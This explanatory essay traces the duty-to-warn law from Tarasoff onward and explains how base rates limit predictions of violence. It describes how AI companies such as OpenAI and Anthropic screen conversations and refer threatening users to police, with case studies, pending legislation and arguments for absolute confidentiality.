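# How well clinicians predict violence, and when AI services should report what users tell them

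## Confidentiality, its exceptions, and how predictions are scored

Doctors, psychologists and lawyers promise to keep what a patient or client tells them confidential. The best-known exception concerns people who seem likely to hurt someone. Since the 1970s, the law in much of the United States has expected a therapist who learns of such a danger to act on it, which can mean calling the police or the person at risk. Companies that run AI services, such as chatbots, now face a similar decision, because some users tell these services that they intend to kill someone and the company has to choose whether to tell anyone outside it. Companies make this choice for far more people than any clinic sees, and they do so without having examined them.

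Here, a disclosure is what a person tells a clinician or an AI service about thoughts, acts or plans. The clinician or service makes a report by passing that disclosure to someone outside, such as the police, a relative or the possible victim, without the person's consent. Confusingly, statutes often use "disclosure" for reporting too. The law on reports grew out of a single killing in California.

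### The Tarasoff case

Prosenjit Poddar entered the University of California at Berkeley in 1967. He met Tatiana Tarasoff at folk dancing classes and fell in love with her. She did not return the feeling, and he became severely depressed. By August 1969 he was an outpatient at the university's Cowell Memorial Hospital, where he saw a psychologist, Lawrence Moore. The account of what happened next comes from the complaints Tatiana's parents filed, as set out in the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). No trial had tested their allegations when the court ruled.

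Poddar told Moore that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana. Moore and two colleagues decided that a mental hospital should hold Poddar for observation. Moore told two campus police officers, then wrote to their chief to ask for help. Officers took Poddar into custody, judged him rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from Tatiana. Harvey Powelson, who directed the psychiatry department at the hospital where Moore worked, then asked the police to return Moore's letter. He had the copies and Moore's therapy notes destroyed, and ordered that Poddar not be placed in a facility for 72-hour evaluation. Poddar persuaded Tatiana's brother to share an apartment with him near her home. On October 27, shortly after she returned from Brazil, Poddar went to her home and killed her.

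Moore predicted the violence correctly and reported it to the police, who questioned the right man and released him, but nobody told Tatiana or her parents. People often misremember the case as one about a therapist who kept a secret.

The parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. A trial court dismissed the suit, but in December 1974 the California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* that the therapists had a duty to warn. The court then agreed to rehear the case, and in July 1976 it replaced the duty to warn with a broader duty to protect.

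The parents had to overcome an old common-law rule that a person ordinarily has no duty to control what someone else does or to warn the people they endanger. Courts had made an exception for defendants with a special relationship to the dangerous person or to the victim, and the 1976 majority held that a therapist's relationship with a patient was enough. The majority drew on earlier decisions holding doctors liable to people who caught a contagious disease from a patient.

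The duty arises when a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession. The therapist must then use "reasonable care to protect the intended victim". Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim or someone likely to pass the warning on, calling the police, or taking some other step. The test is ordinary negligence, so a therapist is not liable for a competent judgment that turns out to be wrong.

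Much of the parents' suit still failed. The police had no duty to warn Tatiana because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar, and a statute protected them from liability for letting him go. Because the therapists worked for a public university, another statute protected them from any claim that they should have had Poddar confined, which left only the claim that they failed to warn. Four justices joined the majority opinion. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had predicted the violence, and he would have dropped the words about what a therapist "should" have foreseen. Justice Clark, joined by Justice McComb, rejected the duty altogether.

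### How the states divided

The ruling applied only in California, and the state's legislature narrowed it within a decade. Civil Code section 43.92, first passed in 1985, was meant to limit therapists' liability under *Tarasoff*, according to the notes to the state's model jury instructions in Justia's *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist's Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient's Threat*. The statute bars a suit unless the patient has communicated a serious threat against a victim whom the therapist could reasonably identify, so therapists cannot be sued merely because they should have foreseen the danger.

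An older version of the California statute, quoted in *Back to the Past in California*, concerned a failure to "warn of and protect" the victim. The article explains that the legislature meant a warning to be one way of gaining immunity, not the only one. A 2012 amendment, reproduced in the California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012), removed the reference to warning and kept the duty to protect, while asking courts to keep interpreting the section as they had before. California also requires a licensed psychotherapist who hears such a threat to report the patient to local police within 24 hours, according to CAMFT's *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, a guide from an association of family therapists. This is mandatory reporting in the strict sense, and it is part of a body of law meant to keep guns from people who make threats.

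Elsewhere, courts and legislatures settled on three broad kinds of rule:

- **Mandatory.** Most states impose some duty to warn or protect. A New Jersey court adopted the reasoning of *Tarasoff* in 1979, and the state's legislature later wrote a duty into statute.
- **Permissive.** A smaller group of states allow a therapist to make a report but do not require it. Texas law lets a professional alert medical staff or the police to a probable and imminent injury. In 1999 the Texas Supreme Court declined to turn that permission into a duty to warn.
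- **No duty.** In a few states neither statute nor case law has established a duty to warn. North Carolina's Court of Appeals refused in 2002 to recognise one for psychiatrists.

The rules vary a good deal within each label, especially among the mandatory states. California's duty applies only when a patient has threatened an identifiable victim. Washington's Supreme Court held in 2016 that a psychiatrist treating an outpatient may owe a duty to anyone the patient could foreseeably harm, including people he never threatened. A therapist in Washington could therefore face a lawsuit over violence that would give nobody a claim in California. In Texas, a therapist could stay silent about an explicit threat without breaching any duty to the victim.

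### Confidentiality and privilege

Two protections, confidentiality and privilege, cover what a client or patient says. Confidentiality limits what a professional may tell anyone, while privilege is a rule of evidence that keeps certain communications out of court. According to the comments to Minnesota's rules for lawyers, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, privilege applies when a court or similar body tries to make a lawyer give evidence. Confidentiality applies in all other situations and covers all information about the client's case, whoever supplied it. For example, confidentiality governs whether a therapist may telephone a patient's former wife to warn her about what the patient said in a session, and privilege governs whether a prosecutor can later make the therapist testify about that session.

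The *Tarasoff* opinion conflated confidentiality with privilege, which concerns testimony. Its most quoted sentence is "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins", but the parents were complaining that nobody had given a warning, and no one had asked Moore to testify. The majority borrowed from California's Evidence Code, which lifts the privilege when a patient is dangerous and disclosure is necessary to prevent the harm. Clark objected that this exception covers evidence given under a judge's supervision and settles nothing about a therapist who acts alone. He was right on that narrow point, but the majority could still treat the exception as a sign of how the legislature ranked safety against secrecy.

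The boundary is different in Canada. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Fox* (2026) traces how lawyer-client privilege grew over fifty years from a rule of evidence into a constitutional right that also applies outside the courtroom. Conversations with a doctor or psychologist don't have that status, and judges decide case by case whether to protect them.

### Four thresholds compared

A threshold is the level of risk or evidence at which a professional may or must report. Section 43.92 sets one for California's therapists, and three other rules are useful comparisons.

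The US federal health privacy rule binds health care providers and insurers. The eCFR's *§ 164.512* allows a provider to make a report they believe in good faith is necessary to prevent or lessen a "serious and imminent threat". The report must go to someone reasonably able to reduce the danger, including the target. In *What constitutes a "serious and imminent" threat*, the regulator, HHS, promises not to second-guess a professional's good-faith belief. The rule is stricter about reporting past crimes than future threats. A provider may sometimes help the police find a patient who has admitted to a violent crime, but not if the patient admitted it in therapy or while asking for therapy.

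The American Bar Association's model *Rule 1.6* lets a lawyer reveal what is needed "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". An earlier version also required the harm to be imminent. FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers competing obligations* gives the example of a company that dumps plutonium. Under the earlier version, the company's lawyer could not disclose this, because the plutonium might take years to reach anyone. States can adapt the model rule. Illinois changed "may" to "shall", making disclosure mandatory, as ISBA's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* notes in answering a lawyer who feared for a client addicted to heroin.

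*Smith v. Jones*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1999, concerned a psychiatrist hired by a defence lawyer. According to *Secrets and Lives* (1999), by the law professor Wayne Renke, "Jones" was charged with aggravated sexual assault on a prostitute in Vancouver. In a ninety-minute interview, he told the psychiatrist, "Dr. Smith", that he had planned to kill her, had prepared his basement for it, and meant to kill others afterwards. Smith concluded that without treatment Jones would more likely than not act on his fantasies. When Smith learned that the sentencing judge would not hear this, he asked a court to let him report it. The Supreme Court allowed him to, over a dissent that would have let him disclose his opinion but not what Jones had said. The Court asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk was of death or serious bodily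 harm, and whether the danger was imminent.

| Rule | Harm covered | Imminence required? | Identifiable victim required? | Must or may |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code § 43.92 | "serious threat of physical violence" | No | Yes | Must protect, or risk a lawsuit |
| US health privacy rule, 45 CFR 164.512(j) | "serious and imminent threat" to health or safety | Yes | No: "a person or the public" | May |
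| American Bar Association, Rule 1.6(b)(1) | "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm" | No | No | May |
| *Smith v. Jones* (Canada) | "serious bodily harm or death" | Yes, loosely read | Yes, a person or a group | May; the court did not settle whether a duty exists |

All four require the harm to be serious, but they differ on most other points. If a patient tells a therapist that he will shoot strangers in a crowd some day, without saying where or when, he has named no victim. The eventual victims would therefore have no claim against the therapist under section 43.92 (2026 version, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Civil Code § 43.92*). The federal rule doesn't require a named victim, but it does require an imminent threat, and "some day" is hardly imminent. A lawyer who heard the same words could disclose them if the deaths seemed reasonably certain. The rules also differ on suicide.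 The federal rule and the lawyers' rule cover danger to oneself, while section 43.92 covers only violence towards others.

As Renke reads the Canadian judgment, imminence required a sense of urgency but had no set time limit, so a danger several years off could qualify if it was serious and definite enough. He complains that the court confused how soon the harm would come with how likely it was, and at one point accepted merely "some evidence" of imminence.

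The four rules are vaguest about how likely the harm must be, and none gives a number. Section 43.92 depends on what the patient said and does not mention the probability of violence. The bar association's official comment, which the Oregon State Bar quotes in its guidance to members, makes "reasonably certain" less demanding than it sounds. It says a lawyer whose client has accidentally let toxic waste into a town's water may tell the authorities if there is a "present and substantial risk" that someone who drinks it will fall gravely ill.

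### Scoring a prediction

Researchers who study prediction use a few numbers that are easy to confuse. In a group of 1,000 people, suppose some will commit a violent act within the next year. The base rate is the share who will do so, before anyone knows anything about them as individuals. It depends on the group, the act and the period. For example, the base rate of any assault among patients leaving a psychiatric ward differs from the base rate of murder among everyone who uses a chatbot.

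Suppose a clinician or a piece of software marks some of the 1,000 as high risk. Sensitivity is the share marked high risk among those who go on to act. Specificity is the share left unmarked among those who do not. In this example, both are 70%.

| Of 1,000 people | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Will act | 100 | 10 |
| – marked as high risk (correct) | 70 | 7 |
| – missed | 30 | 3 |
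| Will not act | 900 | 990 |
| – marked as high risk (false alarms) | 270 | 297 |
| – correctly left unmarked | 630 | 693 |
| Share of marked people who act | 70 of 340, or 21% | 7 of 304, or 2% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, the chance that a marked person is really dangerous. It matters most to anyone deciding whether to make a report, because it describes the people whom a report would affect. The skill of the prediction is the same in both columns, but the lower base rate reduces this chance from about one in five to about one in forty-three. At a base rate of 1%, the common reading of "70% sensitivity" as "a 70% chance that this person will act" overstates the risk by a factor of thirty.

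As a formula:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A prediction this good marks 70% of the people who will act and 30% of those who will not, so being marked multiplies a person's odds of acting by 70/30, or about 2.3, whatever the odds were before. Odds of 1 to 9 become roughly 1 to 4, and odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 1 to 42. The base rate would have to be 30% for a marked person to have a 50% chance of acting, which is slightly less than the chance Dr. Smith believed Jones had.

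Better prediction helps less than one might expect. If 10 of 1,000 people will act (a base rate of 1%), a prediction with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would mark 9 of them along with 99 people who will not act, a positive predictive value of 8%. Catching 7 of the 10 with even odds that a marked person will act would require no more than 7 false alarms among the 990 harmless people, or a specificity of 99.3%.

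Studies of risk instruments, the fixed lists of factors that clinicians use to estimate danger, usually summarise accuracy with the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to act had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect instrument gives 1. The prediction in the table, which sorts people into only two groups, has an AUC of 0.70 in both columns. The AUC takes no account of the base rate, so the same AUC can go with a positive predictive value of 21% or of 2%. It also measures performance on pairs of people, whereas clinicians have to decide about one patient at a time.

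Most instruments give a graded score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a person counts as high risk. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more of the people who will act. Suppose an instrument has 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity at one cut-off. If the scores of people who will act and people who won't follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about 0.77, and raising the cut-off until specificity reaches 90% lowers sensitivity to about 41%. At a base rate of 1%, this reduces the false alarms per 1,000 people from 297 to 99, but the instrument identifies 4 of the 10 people who will act instead of 7.

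## What AI companies and lawmakers do now when a user threatens harm

None of the four rules compared above binds a company that offers a general chatbot, so the companies have written their own. A company that screens conversations needs at least two cut-offs, one for the software that selects conversations for human review and one for the reviewers who decide which of those to pass to the police. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published an outline of both stages.

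### From a flag to the police

The outline comes from OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement of April 28, and has four steps:

1. Software analyses what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. If something looks worrying, the software flags the conversation or the account.
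2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material along with the conversation around it, and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke OpenAI's rules, or send the case on for closer study.
3. Staff investigate the small number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm, and rate the overall risk using "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
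4. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This last step is a referral.

Most cases end before the fourth step. OpenAI usually bans users who break its rules on violence, and it also tries to find their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a referral, which would be hard to take back once the police had the messages.

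"Imminent and credible" resembles the "serious and imminent threat" of the US health privacy rule, but OpenAI interprets its phrase flexibly. The company explains that a user may be dangerous without having discussed the target, means or timing of an attack in ChatGPT. Its reviewers could therefore refer a user who wrote only that he would shoot strangers some day, a threat too vague for California's statute, if they concluded from other signs that an attack was close. "Credible" concerns how likely the harm is, which the legal rules mostly leave vague. But OpenAI has not defined it numerically, and the April statement does not include the structured criteria.

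The procedure also depends on how many people are available to read what the software flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" with millions of messages to read and no prospect of keeping up. If the team is that far behind, making the software more sensitive would lengthen the queue before it produced any more referrals, and an imminent threat may no longer be imminent by the time a reviewer reads it. OpenAI's statement gives no figures for flags, reviewers or waiting times.

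### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and injured more than two dozen in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Ann O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account of events in a February 26 letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that OpenAI's software detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The Wall Street Journal later reported that employees had considered alerting the police and that the company decided against it.

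The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. It then reported the account to the police. A ban alone can therefore leave a company knowing less about a user it had reason to watch.

Two days after a meeting with Solomon and three other ministers, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point users in distress to local help, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically review the cut-offs its software uses to detect violence. It would also keep revising its criteria for referral. The company had loosened these criteria some months earlier, on the advice of mental health, behavioural and police experts, so that it could refer a user even if the user had not revealed a target, means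 and timing. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it found that account today.

That last claim is hard to assess. OpenAI made it after the killings, when everyone knew which account mattered. O'Leary did not say how many other accounts the looser criteria would have caught, and most of those might have belonged to people who would never have hurt anyone. She also did not describe what the shooter had written. Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* repeats reports that the attacker used ChatGPT to plan the shooting, which would be hard to reconcile with the reviewers' finding unless the planning happened on the second account or after the ban. Without the conversations, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers misread a clear warning or correctly applied criteria that were too strict.

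In *Tarasoff* the police received a report but let the patient go, whereas OpenAI made no report to the police, so they had nothing to investigate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April 2026, a few days before the company published its four-step outline.

### Suicide, teenagers and milder responses

OpenAI's fourth step covers only harm to other people. The company's 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* explains that ChatGPT directs suicidal users to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or the Samaritans in Britain. Conversations about harming others go to human reviewers. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy. The federal health privacy rule gives doctors more latitude with suicidal patients.

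OpenAI has introduced or announced several responses, short of calling the police, for teenagers and for people who seem fixated on violence but have made no clear threat.

| What OpenAI detects | What happens to the user | Who else may hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| An adult talks of suicide | ChatGPT gives crisis lines and urges the user to seek help | A trusted contact, under a feature promised in April 2026 |
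| A teenager with a linked account seems acutely distressed | ChatGPT gives crisis lines and urges the user to seek help | A parent |
| A teenager with a linked account breaks the rules on violence | OpenAI deactivates the account | A parent, since July 2026 |
| A user of any age seems fixated on violence | ChatGPT ends the chat; OpenAI may pause the account if this recurs | No one yet; OpenAI plans to alert parents when it pauses a teenager's account |
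| A user poses an imminent and credible risk to others | OpenAI can close the account | The police |

An alert to a parent is a limited kind of report, in the sense used here. Parents cannot read the teenager's conversations, but if the software and a human reviewer both detect possible signs of acute distress, the parent gets an email, text message or phone notification with only the information they need to help. An alert to a trusted contact is different because an adult user chooses that person in advance, and so consents to them being told.

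Parents receive these alerts only if they have linked their account to the teenager's. OpenAI also uses software to guess from behaviour and other signals which users are under 18, and moves them into a more restricted version of ChatGPT, but this does not identify their parents. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) describes the version for ages 13 to 17, which OpenAI began releasing on August 18, and cautions that both age prediction and parental monitoring have limits.

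OpenAI announced the automatic ending of chats on October 30, 2026, in the same post that gave its first widely reported count of referrals to law enforcement. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of the year (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), or slightly more than two a day across a service with hundreds of millions of users. *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company did not break the figure down by country or outcome and gave no earlier quarter for comparison. The company also did not disclose how many accounts it had banned or paused. Readers therefore cannot work out what share of flagged users OpenAI refers, or what share of the people it refers turn out to be dangerous. OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one that covers the second half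 of 2026 and includes anonymised examples and some data.

### Three referrals

A few referrals to police have become public through court records, police reports and journalists. They show what information the company had when it called the police, and how the users later explained themselves. They are not a representative sample, because cases in which an officer visits the user and takes no further action rarely make the news.

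#### Darren Zhou

Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida, began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about his break-up with a girlfriend of six months. According to a USA Today report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), he described her interests, the places she went and his jealousy of the men around her. He soon began writing about rape, murder and suicide. He wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month and that if he could not have her, nobody would.

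According to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, Zhou also described a plan to wait for her in the car park of a sports facility, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun. His lawyer later said he owned no guns.

OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the Palm Beach County sheriff's office two months of Zhou's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. By then he was threatening the woman's family as well. A deputy who read the file concluded that Zhou had been rehearsing and planning rather than vaguely venting.

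Deputies went to check on the woman, who was 21. She told them she had ended the relationship by phone because she feared how he would react in person. Since then he had pursued her with calls, texts and social media messages, and had used apps to generate new phone numbers. She had kept screenshots, many of them abusive or threatening. Police arrested Zhou that month, and prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawfully using a phone, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. On August 13 he pleaded guilty to all three charges in a deal that kept him out of prison and left him without a felony conviction. He received eight years of probation and, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, two years of electronic monitoring.

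This referral has the best support of the three, because the police could compare what Zhou told ChatGPT with evidence from someone else. But the Asia Business Daily reports that he promised in March to kill her by the end of the month. If that is right, the deadline had passed at least a month before the sheriff's office received the messages. It is unclear how much of that delay was due to OpenAI and how much to the FBI.

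#### The San Francisco threat

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a man to the San Francisco police for threatening its chief executive, Dario Amodei. On a Friday afternoon, the man had told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and named Amodei as his target. Anthropic banned him and notified the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday morning, telling them that he intended to kill its employees. A spokesperson described this to the San Francisco Standard, which obtained the police report, as "our safeguards process working as intended". *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the newspaper's findings.

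The man told the Standard that he had been joking. When the paper published its story on September 4, the police had not arrested or charged him. The American Prospect, citing the Standard's reporting, says Anthropic refused to show the police his messages and cited an internal policy. Officers therefore had to assess the threat from the company's description of what he had written. A joke and a plan can look the same in a summary, because often only the exact wording distinguishes them.

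The threat in this case was against Anthropic's own staff, and any business would call the police about someone who claimed to have bought a rifle to shoot its employees. Days later, according to The Wall Street Journal, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. The company told the Journal in July that it follows worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and some of the people it reported to the police were already on its security team's list. How it acted here may therefore be a poor guide to what it does when a user threatens a stranger.

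#### The Florida sheriff's office

About six weeks later, Anthropic reported a threat against someone else. The user, a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs, told Claude just after 5 a.m. on a Saturday that she was going to shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next night, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and because they were so severe, human reviewers read them and alerted the police. Deputies arrested her at home (Constantin, 2026, *You are never truly anonymous*). She is charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida.

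Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, quotes the sheriff's statement that the woman told investigators she used Claude as a "diary". Sarah had made the same comparison from the other side of the screen. If the woman was telling the truth, she was not threatening anyone in the ordinary sense, since she did not expect another person to read what she wrote. But people also write down real plans in diaries, so her explanation leaves open whether she would have acted on what she wrote.

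In both Anthropic cases, the public evidence of danger consists almost entirely of what the user typed. The innocent explanations are weak evidence either way, because someone who had meant every word would have the same reason to call it a joke. Nobody was shot, but that would be true whether the intervention prevented violence or was unnecessary.

A fourth case, from December 2026, shows that these reports can cross borders. A man in South Korea threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude, and the company gave his messages and user data to the FBI. South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*. In this case Anthropic handed over the messages that it had withheld from officers in San Francisco.

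### What companies publish

Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, accepts that Anthropic had reason to call the police in both of its American cases, but complains that nobody outside the company can see how it reached those decisions. Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, what threshold applies, or what happens to conversations that fall just below it.

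*AI Accomplices?* examines what Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Baidu tell the public about how they handle violent content. Susan Ariel Aaronson, of George Washington University and the Canadian think tank CIGI, wrote the paper with Michael Moreno, a former researcher at the university, and CIGI published it on November 23, 2026. Brinsa says the two were looking for the chain of decisions that leads from a flag to a call to the police.

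Any reporting rule is limited to conversations the company can see. Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls or rents, and can screen what passes through them. Meta has released its Llama models for anyone to download. When someone runs a copy on their own machine, Meta doesn't see the conversation, so it can't flag it or refer the user to anyone. A user who worries about being reported can switch to such a model, while companies that screen conversations still see those of users who haven't thought to switch.

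OpenAI's outline is fuller than what Brinsa found at Anthropic, but it leaves similar gaps. Users can learn from it that software and people may examine a conversation, and that a sufficiently alarming one can be reported to the police, but they could not predict whether a particular message would be.

### What the law requires

American law lets a company make these referrals but generally does not require it to. The main federal statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, restricts when a provider of email or similar services may disclose the contents of people's messages. But it lets a provider give messages to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay.

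This exception is broader than California's rule for therapists because it covers danger to "any person", including the user, and does not require an identifiable victim. It is also narrower, because it permits disclosure only to a government body. A therapist can meet the *Tarasoff* duty by telephoning the person at risk, but a company using the emergency exception has to tell the authorities and rely on them to pass the warning on. In Zhou's case, the message went from OpenAI to the FBI, then to the sheriff, and then to the woman.

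Whether the Act covers chatbots is also debatable. Congress wrote it for services that carry or store messages between people, but a chatbot user is writing to the company's own system. If the Act does not apply, the company is even freer to disclose what users write, limited mainly by its own privacy policy.

Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse imagery to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when they learn of it on their services. No federal law imposes an equivalent duty for threats of violence.

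Two state laws from 2025 regulate companion chatbots, and both are mainly about suicide. New York requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. California's SB 243 requires a protocol that includes referring suicidal users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators in California must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these referrals they made, without identifying anyone. Neither law requires operators to tell anyone else about a particular user, so neither requires a report in the sense used here.

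Courts could still create a duty that legislatures have not, as California's did in 1976. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* covers a federal suit over the April 2025 attack at Florida State University, in which two people died and six were wounded. The plaintiffs allege that the accused gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. They argue that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. A court that accepted this argument would give an AI company a duty close to a therapist's duty to protect, but owed to the public at large, which is closer to Washington's rule than to California's.

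#### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada has come closest to passing a statute that deals with both threats and suicide. Its government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026, four months after Tumbler Ridge. The bill would cover chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, if they have more than a set number of users or the government designates them.

Under Bill C-34's main requirement for chatbots, a service would have to stop the conversation immediately and direct the user to crisis help if the user expressed suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could cause death or serious injury. According to the law firm Osler's summary, *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the crisis help must be appropriate, available at that moment and able to connect the user with a person. The bill thus treats suicide and violence alike, whereas OpenAI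 treats them separately. It also does not require the danger to be imminent or credible, so a plan for next year would trigger the same response as a plan for tonight.

The bill is much less strict about notifying the police. Each company would have to publish a digital safety plan that includes its criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or another force about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious bodily harm. It would also have to publish statistics on the notifications it made. As Osler words the provision, a company with no such criteria could apparently comply without listing any. "Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk" is a lower standard than OpenAI's "imminent and credible", but it only defines what the company must write about. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines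 on when services should notify the RCMP that someone may kill or seriously harm another person, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

According to the same summary, services would not have to monitor proactively for all harmful content. But a chatbot can hardly interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill unless software is checking for such statements. The companies would need much the same screening that OpenAI and Anthropic already do, and would have to decide for themselves whether to tell anyone about the results.

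A company that broke the rules could pay a penalty of up to 10 million dollars or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and some offences carry higher fines.

As of December 5, 2026, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended it there, and his party has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. The main disputes MediaPolicy.ca describes are over a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hateful content, not over when a chatbot company should call the police.

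## The case for keeping what users say confidential

A few ethicists, and two of the seven judges who decided *Tarasoff*, have argued that reporting dangerous people makes others less safe, the opposite of what companies assume when they refer users to the police. These ethicists and judges expect dangerous people to keep quiet if they know a listener may report them, so nobody gets the chance to talk them out of violence. In the absolute version of this view, the listener never reports anyone, while in a milder version the listener tells outsiders only with the person's consent.

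### Why an exception might protect nobody

Michael Kottow, a physician and ethicist, argued in 1986 that medical confidentiality has to be complete. Christopher Jones (2011), in *The Effect of Confidentiality Practice on Patients’ Willingness to Seek Health Care*, summarises Kottow's reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An exception must either follow a rule written in advance or leave the choice to the doctor.
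2. Governments and others can bend a written rule to political or social ends.
3. Doctors who use their own discretion will decide similar cases differently, so patients can't predict what will happen to them.
4. Either way, patients cannot trust a promise of confidentiality that has exceptions.

OpenAI's referral criteria are open to both complaints, because the company loosened them without publishing them and its reviewers apply them case by case. But a patient or user who only partly trusts a promise of confidentiality may still talk, so Kottow needs to explain who would stay silent and what would be lost.

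The philosopher Kenneth Kipnis (2003), in *In Defense of Absolute Confidentiality*, supplied one, and developed it further in 2006. He starts by conceding a good deal to his opponents. His patient is an adult who sought treatment freely and has said enough to convince a professional that he will kill or seriously injure a particular person. Kipnis also assumes that a report would bring that person protection. His argument therefore doesn't depend on therapists being bad at predicting violence:

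1. A doctor who is prepared to report some disclosures must say so beforehand, and explain what she would pass on, to whom, and what could follow. To promise confidentiality and then break it would be fraud.
2. Some patients who hear this warning will accept that the doctor may tell others, and some will not.
3. If a patient accepts it, the doctor can ask for his consent and then warn the victim without breaking any promise. She doesn't need an exception.
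4. If a patient does not accept it, he keeps his plans to himself. The doctor learns nothing, so she has nothing to report.
5. Had she promised complete confidentiality, he might have told her. She could then have tried medication, counselling or monitoring, or persuaded him to give up his weapons or enter hospital.
6. The exception therefore gives victims no extra protection when patients would consent, and leaves them in more danger when patients would not.

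Some people who object to being reported will talk anyway, because they are desperate or impulsive, or have forgotten the warning. This is the weak point in the argument, which assumes that everyone who objects will stay silent. OpenAI said in a public blog post in 2025 that it might refer users to the police, and Darren Zhou still described his plans to ChatGPT in 2026. Kipnis could answer that a blog post is not a warning, and that Zhou may never have seen it. But a patient who signs a form at his first appointment may not remember it months later either. When people like this talk, a reporting rule leads to warnings that a doctor bound to silence could not give.

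Kipnis's 2006 paper drew several critical replies. Duncan and Newson (2006), in *Clinical Genetics and the Problem With Unqualified Confidentiality*, found his argument about preventing harm to third parties persuasive but saw difficulties with it in their own field. Berg, in *A Qualified Defense of Legal Disclosure Requirements*, doubted that the argument extends beyond the case Kipnis chose. Kipnis himself excludes children brought in by their parents, people in custody, and patients sent by someone else for an independent evaluation. His argument therefore doesn't cover the defendant in *Smith v. Jones*, whose lawyer had hired the psychiatrist, and it would need extra steps to apply to a teenager using ChatGPT.

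### Clark's prediction of more violence

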